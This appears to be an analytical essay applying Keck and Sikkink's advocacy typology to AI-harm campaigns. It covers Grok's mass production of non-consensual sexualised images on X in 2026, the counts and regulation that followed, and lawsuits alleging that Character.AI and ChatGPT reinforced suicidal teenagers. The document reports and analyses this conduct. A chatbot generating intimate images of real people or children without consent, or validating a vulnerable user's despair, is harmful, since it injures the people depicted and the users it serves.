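# Keck and Sikkink's four advocacy tactics applied to campaigns on AI incidents and harms

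## The four tactics and how Keck and Sikkink derived them

Information politics, symbolic politics, leverage politics and accountability politics are four tactics that activists use when they campaign across national borders. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named and defined them in 1998, after studying campaigns over human rights, the environment and violence against women. Most of those campaigns targeted governments, but some targeted companies. One of the best known of the company campaigns was a seven-year boycott of the Swiss food company Nestlé over its sales of baby milk in poor countries.

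Campaigners now use the same tactics against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and against the agencies and businesses that use them. In earlier campaigns, survivors of secret prisons could describe what happened inside them, but people harmed by an AI system often cannot say how it works, how often it fails or what its maker knew beforehand, because the company holds those facts and may decline to release them. Applying the 1998 scheme to AI therefore raises the questions of which of the four tactics depend on facts that companies withhold, and whether activists can hold a company to its promises when no independent examiner has seen what it does.

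### Networks and the cases behind the typology

The four tactics come from Keck and Sikkink's *Activists beyond borders* (1998). Keck studied Brazilian politics and taught at Johns Hopkins University until 2016. Sikkink is an international relations scholar known for her work on human rights, norms and transitional justice, according to Harvard's *Kathryn Sikkink* page. Their book won the Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order, and Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, in *Building and Sustaining the Ecosystem of Transnational Advocacy*, call its framework "a foundational reference point" for newer work on the subject.

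The book is about transnational advocacy networks, which are made up of people and organisations in several countries who work on one issue, share values and a vocabulary, and constantly exchange information and services. Members may include campaign groups, local movements, foundations, churches, trade unions, journalists and sympathetic officials, who can belong to a network even when it campaigns against their own government. Keck and Sikkink put principled ideas at the centre of the definition. Companies and scientists also form cross-border networks, but profit or shared expertise holds those together, whereas members of an advocacy network argue for a principle, often on behalf of others.

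Keck and Sikkink worked inductively, tracing human rights campaigns in Argentina and Mexico, campaigns against deforestation in Brazil and Malaysia, and the international movement against violence towards women, then sorting what activists did into four kinds of tactic. They also found several forerunners, including the Anglo-American campaign against slavery. In 1839 the American abolitionist Theodore Weld and his collaborators published a book of testimony about slavery that drew heavily on Southern newspapers, where slaveholders advertised for runaways and described their scars. Because the typology grew out of cases, it describes what campaigners did, and its categories may overlap or be incomplete, as critics have pointed out.

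### Information politics

Information politics means quickly producing credible, politically usable information and moving it to where it will have the most effect. Credibility matters because a network without money or votes has few other sources of influence, and one exposed fabrication can destroy the trust of every journalist and legislator it depends on. Information is usable when it fits a decision somebody is about to make. A legislator drafting an aid bill can do more with a list of prisoners and their dates of arrest than with a general complaint about repression.

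The activists whom Keck and Sikkink studied circulated testimony alongside facts. Facts show how common a harm is, while testimony from people who lived through it shows outsiders why they should care. Activists combined the two in a simple moral account. According to Keck and Sikkink, a persuasive account must show that the situation is neither natural nor accidental, identify who is responsible, and offer a believable remedy.

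The baby-milk campaign of the 1970s did all of this. Companies were selling powdered infant formula in places where parents could not easily use it safely. At a US Senate hearing, Senator Edward Kennedy asked whether families could properly use a product that requires clean water, sanitation, an adequate income and a parent able to read the instructions in places that lacked them (quoted in Multinational Monitor, 1984). Public health researchers had linked improper bottle feeding to malnutrition and infant deaths, and company promotion to a decline in breastfeeding. The British charity War on Want presented these findings in a 1974 pamphlet, *The Baby Killer*, and a Swiss group, the Third World Action Group, translated it into German under a title that accused Nestlé of killing babies.

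Nestlé sued the Swiss group for defamation, and Keck and Sikkink note that the lawsuit gave the activists a prominent public platform. In 1976 the court in Bern found against the group over the title, but it imposed only small fines, and the judge told Nestlé to reconsider its marketing. Research showing that misuse of formula contributes to infant deaths does not establish that one company kills babies. Keck and Sikkink acknowledge that the tactic needs information that is reliable enough to be believed and dramatic enough to be noticed, and that these requirements can conflict.

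### Symbolic politics

Symbolic politics means using symbols, actions or stories to make a situation clear to an audience that is often far away. After the military coup of March 1976 in Argentina, the armed forces abducted thousands of people, held them in secret detention centres and killed most of them, while denying that they held anyone. From April 1977, mothers of the missing gathered each week in the Plaza de Mayo, the square in front of the presidential palace in Buenos Aires. The police would not let them stand in a group, so they walked in a circle. They wore white headscarves, at first made from cloth nappies.

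A newspaper reader in Paris or Chicago who knew nothing about Argentine politics could understand the photograph of the mothers in their handkerchiefs. The mothers gave people abroad a reason to read the names of the missing. Others collected the facts about who had been taken, where and by whom. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, sent a delegation in November 1976 and published the names of missing people the next year.

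Activists can also make a symbol of an event they did not stage. Keck and Sikkink's example is the 1973 coup in Chile. Human rights groups explained to foreign audiences what the overthrow of an elected government meant, and the shock of the coup brought many new people into the human rights network.

### Leverage politics

Leverage politics means getting a more powerful actor to press the target (the government, company or institution whose conduct a campaign is trying to change). Keck and Sikkink distinguish material leverage, which works through money, trade, votes in international organisations or other benefits, from moral leverage, which works through shame. Activists using moral leverage expose the target's behaviour to outside scrutiny and count on its wish for a good reputation.

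Argentina is again the standard case. Human rights groups gave members of the US Congress and officials in the Carter administration detailed information about the abductions. In 1977 the administration reduced its planned military aid to Argentina, and Congress then passed a law that ended all military assistance from 30 September 1978. In 1978 US officials also offered to release export financing they had withheld if the junta admitted the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, an investigating body of the Organization of American States. The junta agreed, and the commission visited in September 1979.

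Military aid and human rights had been separate subjects in Washington. Activists had to make the abductions prominent, through information and symbols, before officials could tie the aid to the junta's conduct. This order matters to the theory because material leverage in this sense depends on earlier use of the other tactics.

It is harder to say how much the pressure achieved. Abductions fell sharply after 1977, as the pressure grew, and Keck and Sikkink credit the network with part of the improvement. But by 1978 the military had also destroyed the armed groups it had cited to justify the repression, and had already killed many of the people it meant to kill. The commission's visit is the clearest effect of the leverage, because the junta had refused such inspections before and accepted this one as part of a bargain.

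### Accountability politics

Accountability politics means holding powerful actors to policies or principles they have already stated. Activists put a good deal of effort into getting governments to make public statements. Keck and Sikkink argue that even an insincere statement gives activists a standard to measure conduct against, though sceptics tend to dismiss such statements as mere talk. Activists can publicise the gap between what a government said and what it does, and a government that finds this embarrassing may try to close it.

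Their leading example is the Helsinki Accords, which the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other states signed in August 1975. The agreement gave the Soviet leadership the acceptance of Europe's post-war borders it badly wanted. It also included a promise to respect human rights, which the leadership presumably regarded as a minor concession. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a handful of others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected complaints from prisoners, religious believers, would-be emigrants and their families, wrote them up as violations of the Accords, and sent the documents to the signatory governments. Activists in the United States founded a companion organisation, Helsinki Watch, which later became part of Human Rights Watch.

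Accountability politics of this kind needs both a public commitment and evidence of what the target actually does. A target that has made no commitment can reply that it never agreed to the standard, and if there is no evidence, it can claim to meet the standard and nobody outside can show otherwise. Orlov's group had both. Soviet newspapers had printed the text of the Accords, and people whom the state had mistreated could testify, so the activists did not need access to the state's files. The authorities still arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. The remaining members in Moscow dissolved the group in 1982. Keck and Sikkink argue that the Accords revived the Soviet human rights movement and gave activists some protection. That is plausible over the longer run, but the Accords plainly did not protect Orlov.

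Monitoring connects information politics with accountability politics. Keck and Sikkink treat it as a variation on information politics in which activists gather facts to compare conduct with public statements, laws or international standards. The Moscow group did this in its documents. A complaint about a prisoner's treatment became more useful once its writers tied it to a specific promise in an agreement.

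How activists can use a documented gap between promise and practice also depends on where they are. Keck and Sikkink point out that American campaigners can often take such a gap to court, and that many American advocacy organisations therefore specialise in litigation. Brazil gave environmental and consumer groups a right to sue in 1985, but its courts were so slow that the right was of little use.

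### The boomerang pattern and the five stages of influence

Orlov's group wrote to foreign governments because he thought an appeal to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev would get no further than a regional office of the KGB, the security police. He reasoned that a Soviet citizen could reach the Soviet government only through other governments. Keck and Sikkink call this route the boomerang pattern. Groups whose own government will not listen to them pass information to allies abroad. The allies press their own governments or an international organisation, which then press the state that refused to listen.

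Both sides benefit from the arrangement. In the 1980s rubber tappers in the Brazilian Amazon, who made their living from the standing forest, allied themselves with environmental organisations in Washington that were lobbying the development banks funding roads through it. The tappers gained access to people who could delay a loan. The Americans could answer the charge of foreign meddling by saying that they were working with the people who lived in the forest.

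To judge whether a network has any influence, Keck and Sikkink look at five levels of effect:

1. The issue gets onto the agenda, so that people who ignored it now discuss it.
2. Governments, organisations or companies change their stated positions.
3. Institutions change their procedures, for instance by creating a committee, a reporting duty or a code.
4. The target changes its policy.
5. The target changes its behaviour.

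Keck and Sikkink call these stages because they think the earlier ones make the later ones more likely. A government that says it protects a nature reserve is easier to criticise for logging there than one that has never said so. They also distinguish policy from behaviour. A company can rewrite its rules, sincerely or not, and carry on in the field much as before, but an observer who counts announcements will still record a success.

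### When campaigns succeed

Keck and Sikkink found that two kinds of issues suit these campaigns best. The first is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when activists can tell a short causal story that traces the harm to an identifiable responsible party in a few clear steps. The second is the legal denial of equal opportunity. Apartheid in South Africa was an obvious target because the law imposed the discrimination. Racial inequality in Brazil was also severe, but no law required it, and it never drew comparable protest from abroad.

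Activists can assign blame more persuasively when the causal story is short. Nobody needs an explanation of why a torturer is responsible for torture. Holding a general responsible for what a prison guard does takes one more step, which most people accept because armies have chains of command. Activists persuaded the public that the World Bank was responsible for the damage done by dams and roads it had paid for, and the Bank set up an inspection panel in 1993. They had much less success in blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger in countries it lent to. Keck and Sikkink say this was because the chain from a loan condition to hunger is long, and because neither the Fund nor the borrowing governments disclosed exactly what they had negotiated. Secrecy can therefore lengthen a causal story or leave a gap in it, which makes it as much a problem for persuading the public as for proving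 a broken promise.

Two further conditions concern the people involved. The network should be dense, with many members, regular exchange of reliable information, and activists both in the target country and in places where someone has power over the target. The target must also be exposed and sensitive to pressure. It is exposed if somebody holds something it needs, such as aid, loans or customers, and sensitive if it cares about losing that or its good name. If either is missing, the campaign may well fail. For example, a government that receives no aid cannot be threatened with losing it, and one that does not care about its international standing will tolerate a great deal of condemnation.

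### The Nestlé boycott

Keck and Sikkink included companies among the targets from the start, naming the Nestlé Corporation in their list of actors whose policy a network may change. The boycott of Nestlé began in Minneapolis on 4 July 1977 and had spread to ten countries by 1983, according to Swarthmore College's *International groups boycott Nestle products to end indiscriminate advertising, 1977-1984*. It is a clear example of material leverage on a firm, with shoppers as the powerful third party. It was also a boomerang of sorts, because shoppers in Minnesota had a hold over the Swiss company that mothers in Africa, Asia and Latin America lacked.

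The World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action (WABA), which sides with the campaigners, has published a chronology that can be compared with the five stages. The 1978 Senate hearing put the issue on the agenda. Nestlé and three large American formula companies pledged to abide by the recommendations of a 1979 international meeting, then withdrew the pledge at hearings before a US House subcommittee, which Nestlé attended only under threat of subpoena. On 21 May 1981 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, adopted an International Code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes, with only the United States voting against. In January 1984 Nestlé agreed to follow the Code everywhere except Western Europe. The campaigners ended the boycott that October.

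The boycotters' demands in 1977 included an end to consumer advertising and to free supplies for hospitals, according to WABA. Keck and Sikkink judge that the boycott succeeded on advertising and direct promotion to mothers but failed on free supplies, even though these were the companies' most effective way of selling. They attribute the difference to the length of the causal chain. Company advertisements addressed mothers directly. So did the "milk nurses", company sales staff in nursing uniforms who, Multinational Monitor reported, pressed formula on new mothers at home and in hospital. In both cases, the company's influence on the mother's decision was easy to see.

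The story about hospital supplies has more steps. A company donates formula to a maternity ward, and staff give it to newborns because it is there. A baby who feeds from a bottle suckles less, so the mother produces less milk. By the time she goes home, she may need to buy formula, which exposes the baby to the risks of dirty water and diluted powder. Each step is well founded, but the chain includes a doctor or nurse, and Keck and Sikkink argue that the public trusted medical staff to shield patients from commercial influence.

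Records from the late 1980s suggest a second reason, the wording of the promise. The World Health Assembly passed a resolution against free supplies in May 1986, and campaign groups monitoring Nestlé in 1987 and 1988 found what they regarded as violations. But a commission that Nestlé had created in 1982 to monitor the company, under former US senator Edmund Muskie, concluded in 1988 that it was keeping its agreement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nestle's Not 'Dumping' Formula, Panel Finds*. In the commission's reading, Nestlé had agreed not to use free supplies to promote sales, but had not agreed to stop them. Muskie told reporters that if the Assembly wanted manufacturers to end free supplies, "it should say so."

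The text of the 1986 resolution gave Muskie some support, because it called on governments to make sure that maternity wards bought the small amounts of formula they needed through normal channels and placed no direct duty on manufacturers. So the campaigners had evidence of what companies were doing, but the other side could read the commitment differently. The campaigners returned to material leverage and relaunched the boycott in 1988, with ending free and low-cost hospital supplies as a primary aim. WABA reports that the boycott later spread to some 20 countries and that monitoring in that period showed formula companies breaking nearly all of the Code's provisions.

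The baby-milk campaign had advantages that few other campaigns have had. Medical researchers largely agreed about the harm, and the company it targeted sold chocolate and coffee to the same people the activists were recruiting, who could boycott them. Shoppers can't do this to a company that sells mainly to governments or other businesses.

### Incidents, developers, deployers and audits

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Near misses count because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, but they give activists no victim to testify.

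The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the one that uses it on people. A software company that trains a system for ranking job applicants is a developer, and an employer that runs applications through it is a deployer. A company that offers its own chatbot to the public is both. When the two are separate, the causal chain is longer, much as it was when a hospital stood between Nestlé and the mother. The deployer can blame the product, and the developer can blame how the customer used it. Each may also hold facts the other lacks, since the developer knows how it tested the system and the deployer knows whom it was used on and what happened to them.

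An independent audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, by a party that the organisation does not control and that has access to non-public evidence. Campaigners who monitor from outside are independent, but their work falls short of this definition because they can use only what they can see. Muskie's commission is harder to classify. It examined Nestlé's conduct against a written agreement, and its chairman was a public figure with his own reputation, but Nestlé had created the commission. When it cleared the company, the consumer groups did not accept the finding.

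## Grok's sexualised images, 2026: evidence gathered from public outputs

Campaigners often have to get evidence of what an AI system does from the company that runs it. But Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, which xAI owned, and when users asked that account to alter a photo, it posted the result publicly. Researchers could therefore collect and count the pictures without xAI's help.

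The causal chain was also short. xAI both developed and deployed Grok, and the images appeared on its own network, so no customer or hospital stood between the company and the harm. The only other party was the user who typed the request, and xAI has tried to put the responsibility on users.

### The spread and the first limits

Users had been asking Grok to put women in bikinis or lingerie since at least May 2025. On 29 December X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could now reply to a stranger's selfie with a short request, and Grok would publicly post a picture of her in a bikini or a sexual pose. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026),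 in the New York Times, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Some of the women in the pictures were actresses or musicians, and others seemed to be ordinary users. "I didn't give you my permission," one of the women wrote on 5 January about a sexualised picture of herself. French ministers had already reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January. On 6 January, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) described objections from governments around the world.

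X first limited Grok on 9 January (8 January according to the Times), when it allowed only paying users to request images from Grok's account. This reduced the number of images considerably, but Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X said that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The Philippines blocked Grok anyway on 16 January, and lifted the block five days later after xAI committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February.

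Conger and colleagues found that after the second limit the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limit did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

### How the estimate works

On 22 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, published what is now the best-known figure from the scandal. It had drawn a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH used an AI tool to help classify the sample, then scaled the results up to the full set of images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced the counts, and the table adds the range that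 sampling error alone would produce.

| | Found in 20,000 | Share | Scaled to about 4.62 million | 95% range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images, all ages | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | about 19,000 to 28,000 |

Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X (4.62 million divided by 20,000), so the 101 images of children imply roughly 23,000 on X. Another random sample of the same size would probably have contained a different number. For a rare item, the count typically varies by about its square root, here about 10. Roughly 95 samples in 100 fall within twice that, between 81 and 121 images, and multiplying those by 231 gives the range in the table. Chance has a proportionally smaller effect on larger counts, and typically changes the count of 12,995 by only about half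 of one per cent.

The final digits of 23,338 therefore mean very little. "About 20,000, give or take several thousand" would have been fair and just as alarming.

### What the sampling range leaves out

Sampling error is the easiest uncertainty to calculate but probably the least important here. Misclassification is a bigger worry, especially for the images of children. If an AI tool wrongly flagged one image in a thousand as a sexualised child, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 20 false hits. That is a negligible share of the 12,995 images counted as sexualised, but a fifth of the 101 counted as sexualised images of children. People who check the flagged images can remove most of these mistakes, but they can't recover images the tool missed, and age is hard to judge from a picture.

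CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and images showing sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It did not look at the prompts or the original photos, so the estimate can't show how many images altered a real person's photo, how many of those photos were already sexualised, or how many of the people depicted had agreed. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, would probably have counted. The estimate measures how much sexualised material Grok posted and can't be used to work out how many people users abused this way.

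Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. They used one AI model to find the images containing women and a second to classify those as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of posts most likely contained sexualised images of women. At that rate, the total would be about 1.8 million of 4.4 million posts.

Most of the gap between the CCDH and Times results arises because CCDH's 3 million images include men and children. The Independent reported that almost 2 million of them showed women. For women alone, the two results are within about 10% of each other, although the teams used different tools and somewhat different dates. This is decent evidence that the order of magnitude is right. The Times sample was 26 times larger, but a larger sample doesn't correct for a model that misclassifies images.

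Other counts from the same weeks varied widely with the definitions researchers used. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, found that 53% of some 20,000 images from the last week of December showed people in minimal attire. TechSpot reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%. AI Forensics also found that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, four times the share CCDH found, but it counted all such images, sexualised or not.

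### What the number added

The estimate can't explain X's first responses because it came out on 22 January, after both limits, all three national blocks and the start of the British and Californian investigations. The pressure on X had come from victims, reporters and ministers. The earlier counts also contributed, including the one AI Forensics published on 5 January, four days before the first limit.

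CCDH supplied a figure that people could keep using after the news had passed. The figure may have mattered more than usual because campaigners could not show the images themselves. Human rights groups could circulate a photograph of the mothers in the Plaza de Mayo, but reprinting a sexualised picture of a woman who never agreed to it repeats the abuse, so campaigners had to use numbers and short verbal descriptions instead.

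CCDH counted sexualised images, a category that includes swimwear, and its central estimate for images of children was 23,000, with about 19,000 at the low end. Later accounts described these findings more loosely. In March, *EU, apps that “strip” people are under scrutiny* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) referred to 3 million "sexually explicit" images and 20,000 artificial reproductions of child sexual abuse. In December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reported "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. Keck and Sikkink warn that information must be both reliable and dramatic. CCDH's careful version was dramatic enough, and the looser ones give a defendant something to attack.

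As of 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, Engadget reported, and some images stayed reachable at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts. This finding is less famous but is more direct evidence of the company's conduct. X had just announced "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and Musk had said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Strictly, the CCDH count doesn't refute him, since a child in a bikini is not naked, but it does show that he answered a narrower question than people were asking.

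Collecting public posts carries risks. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over data it collected from X to document hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when the Grok estimate appeared. The raw numbers also came through analytics firms that collect posts from X. Such firms use X's own data interface, so the company has some control over how easily outsiders can count posts.

### App stores, regulators and courts

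Campaigners sought leverage through Apple and Google, which distribute Grok's app, as well as through governments. A coalition of 28 digital rights, child safety and women's organisations wrote to both companies, whose rules already prohibit apps of this kind. The coalition combined leverage with accountability politics by asking the companies to enforce their own policies. Neither had removed Grok by 22 January, though both had removed similar "nudifying" apps from other developers, and neither answered Engadget's questions.

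Regulators had far more formal power than the coalition but moved slowly. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. It had announced no outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) told technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against intimate deepfakes, and published an update on its Grok investigation in October.

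Indonesia had needed less than two weeks. Part of the difference is legal. Griffiths (2026) explained on Ofcom's behalf, in the letter *Online Safety Act* to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom must ask a court before it can disrupt a service. Even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. The letter does not mention Grok, but it suggests that Parliament might give Ofcom a power to require interim action in urgent cases.

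In court, the dispute is over who made the images. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, Hutchinson (2026) reported that several more plaintiffs alleged in November that Grok had produced naked images from photos taken when they were children.

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued under their states' consumer protection laws. Their suits rely heavily on press investigations, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Virginia, which wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to win users. It also alleges that X's January statements about its new limits were false or misleading, because the app and website kept producing the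 images. The second allegation is accountability politics in the form Keck and Sikkink thought typical of the United States, in which someone goes to court over a gap between promise and practice.

### The company's replies

The earliest apparent admission came from Grok's account, which posted in the first days of January: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A language model may well have generated that sentence, so it is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew.

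X's spokesperson said that anyone who prompts Grok for illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. xAI answered many reporters with an automated message that read "Legacy Media Lies", and neither company responded when the Times asked about the estimates. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It was the first case of its kind, according to Stanciuc's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), and at least two more suits against users followed. National Memo's *Musk Fighting To Protect AI Apps (Such As Grok)* (2026) reported that xAI also went to federal court in July to block a Minnesota law against nudification tools.

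The company, renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence by November, replied to the Virginia and Oregon suits that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", that it acts against accounts and notifies the police, and that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". People who deliberately make such images bear responsibility, and the police can prosecute them, but the developer may also be responsible for not making Grok refuse when it could have.

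### How far Grok drove the EU ban

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Grok scandal contributed a good deal to the ban. The Commission's proposed amendments to the AI Act, published in November 2025, a month before the scandal, contained no such ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. On 15 January 2026, after the backlash over Grok, 57 members of the European Parliament called for one, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). CCDH published its estimate a week later, and it entered the debate as supporting material.

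Other causes contributed. Apps that undress people in photos had been around for years, and a bill to amend the AI Act was already under consideration, so supporters did not have to wait for a new one. Members were at first divided over an explicit ban, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. In March the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions, the Parliament through an amendment by its Green group, Greens/EFA. The Parliament gave final approval by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, but that vote covered the whole package, including postponed deadlines for high-risk systems.

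The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the widespread use of such systems as the reason for the ban and does not mention Grok, so calling it a Grok law would go too far. Without the scandal, though, the ban would probably have come later and in a different bill.

The ban covers systems that developers intend for making such images, as well as any system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. It can therefore apply to a general chatbot such as Grok, which a rule confined to dedicated undressing apps would have left out. But the part that protects adults applies only to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble excludes partly nude pictures that reveal neither. The ban would therefore not cover many of the bikini pictures that started the scandal, though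 other laws may. CCDH's figures are not detailed enough to work out how many of the 3 million images it would cover.

Enforcement has only begun. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The app stores had not answered reporters in January.

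Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites still opened in Germany and Italy that morning. Testers gave ten sites a photorealistic image of a person who does not exist, to avoid harming a real one. None of the sites refused it on grounds of content, and six returned a nude picture for free. The testers could not check whether the sites would refuse a real woman's photo uploaded without her consent, because doing so would itself be abuse. Mantzarlis argues that regulators will need either full visibility into how the sites process uploads or a legal way to test them with donated photos.

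### What outsiders could not see

The estimates all cover images that Grok posted publicly on X. They exclude images users made privately through the app and website, where reporters found more graphic material. The true total of sexualised images is therefore larger than any published figure, and only the company could calculate by how much.

The decisions behind the safeguards are mostly hidden too. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. xAI had published some of the instructions that steer Grok, and Virginia's suit quotes one that told it to "assume good intent". Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". There is no public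 record of who decided to release the feature, what tests they ran beforehand or what the results were. A regulator will need that record to decide whether the safeguards were "reasonable and adequate", and can't get it from the public images.

### Tactics used and stage reached

Information politics worked with almost no cooperation from the target. Campaigners had less control over symbolic politics, because the bikini requests became the symbol of the scandal and Musk had helped to make them popular. Moral leverage seems to have been weak against a company that answered press questions with an automated insult, but material leverage worked quickly when governments closed off a market. In Keck and Sikkink's terms, the company was vulnerable to material pressure but not very sensitive to moral pressure. The order of events fits that reading, though it doesn't prove that the blocks, rather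 than the general outcry, caused the second limit.

Campaigners could practise accountability politics without an auditor as long as the promise concerned something visible. After 14 January, any paying user could ask Grok's account for a bikini picture and see whether X was keeping its promise.

The campaign put the issue on the agenda within days and changed the company's stated position within about two weeks. By December it had also contributed to a change in EU policy. Behaviour, the fifth stage, changed in part. Grok's X account posted fewer sexualised images, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated material was still on the platform.

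## Teenagers harmed after chatbot conversations: families' testimony and chat records

Unlike Grok's public pictures, chatbot conversations are usually private. When a teenager is harmed after months of these conversations, the records are on the teenager's devices and the company's servers, and the parents may be the only outsiders who ever read them. Since October 2024, parents who found such records after a child's death have used them in lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI and in a public campaign.

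Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, lets users talk to invented companions, most of them created by other users. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant. According to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a survey of court dockets, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of late October 2026, so the families' accounts of what the chatbots did are still allegations.

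### The parents go public

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. She alleged that he died by suicide after long, intimate exchanges with the app's companions. Two Texas parents sued that December. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork.

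Two advocacy law firms handled much of the families' litigation. The Social Media Victims Law Center began in 2021 by suing social media companies on behalf of families, and the Tech Justice Law Project brings cases for people harmed by technology products. They filed Garcia's suit together. Tech Justice then drew on its findings to prepare the Raines' suit with another firm, according to a petition filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

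On 16 September 2025 Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother using the name Jane Doe testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Raine described how a chatbot that had helped his son with homework became the boy's confidant. Garcia said she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. Witnesses from the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, spoke about teenagers in general. Common Sense Media had found that year that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

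### Why a named child matters

The parents describe a risk that a language model trained to be agreeable may, over a long conversation, reinforce a vulnerable person's despair. Few people outside the industry would have an opinion about this risk in the abstract, but most can understand a parent who reads a dead child's messages and finds that the child had been confiding in a chatbot. That makes the parents' testimony symbolic politics in Keck and Sikkink's sense.

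Like Garcia, the mothers in the Plaza de Mayo drew their authority from being parents. But they spoke for thousands of missing people whose names human rights groups had collected, whereas Garcia at first spoke for one child, and the lawyers had to look for the other cases afterwards.

Charbel Habib, an engineer from Rabieh in Lebanon, joined the campaign in October 2026. His 15-year-old son, Mathias, had died in April. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias as a boy who painted, took photographs and made peace among his friends. In a statement released by Tech Justice Law (2026), Habib granted that AI would help cure cancer, but said none of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old. Because OpenAI may talk to children, he said, "I can no longer talk to mine." His concession makes the statement more persuasive because it narrows his demand to one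 a legislator could meet.

Habib also followed a version of the boomerang pattern. Lebanese police examined his son's devices, but the family received no information for three months, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). He eventually reached American lawyers, who could sue OpenAI where it is based.

Campaigners have to limit what they publish. Detailed accounts of a suicide can endanger other vulnerable people, so newspapers should often leave out the passages that might most disturb a jury. Campaigners against Grok had a similar problem with its images.

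### From single deaths to a pattern

On 6 November 2025 the lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) noted that these raised the possibility of a mass tort, in which many people sue over the same product. The lawyers then asked the California courts to assign the seven cases and the Raines' case to one judge.

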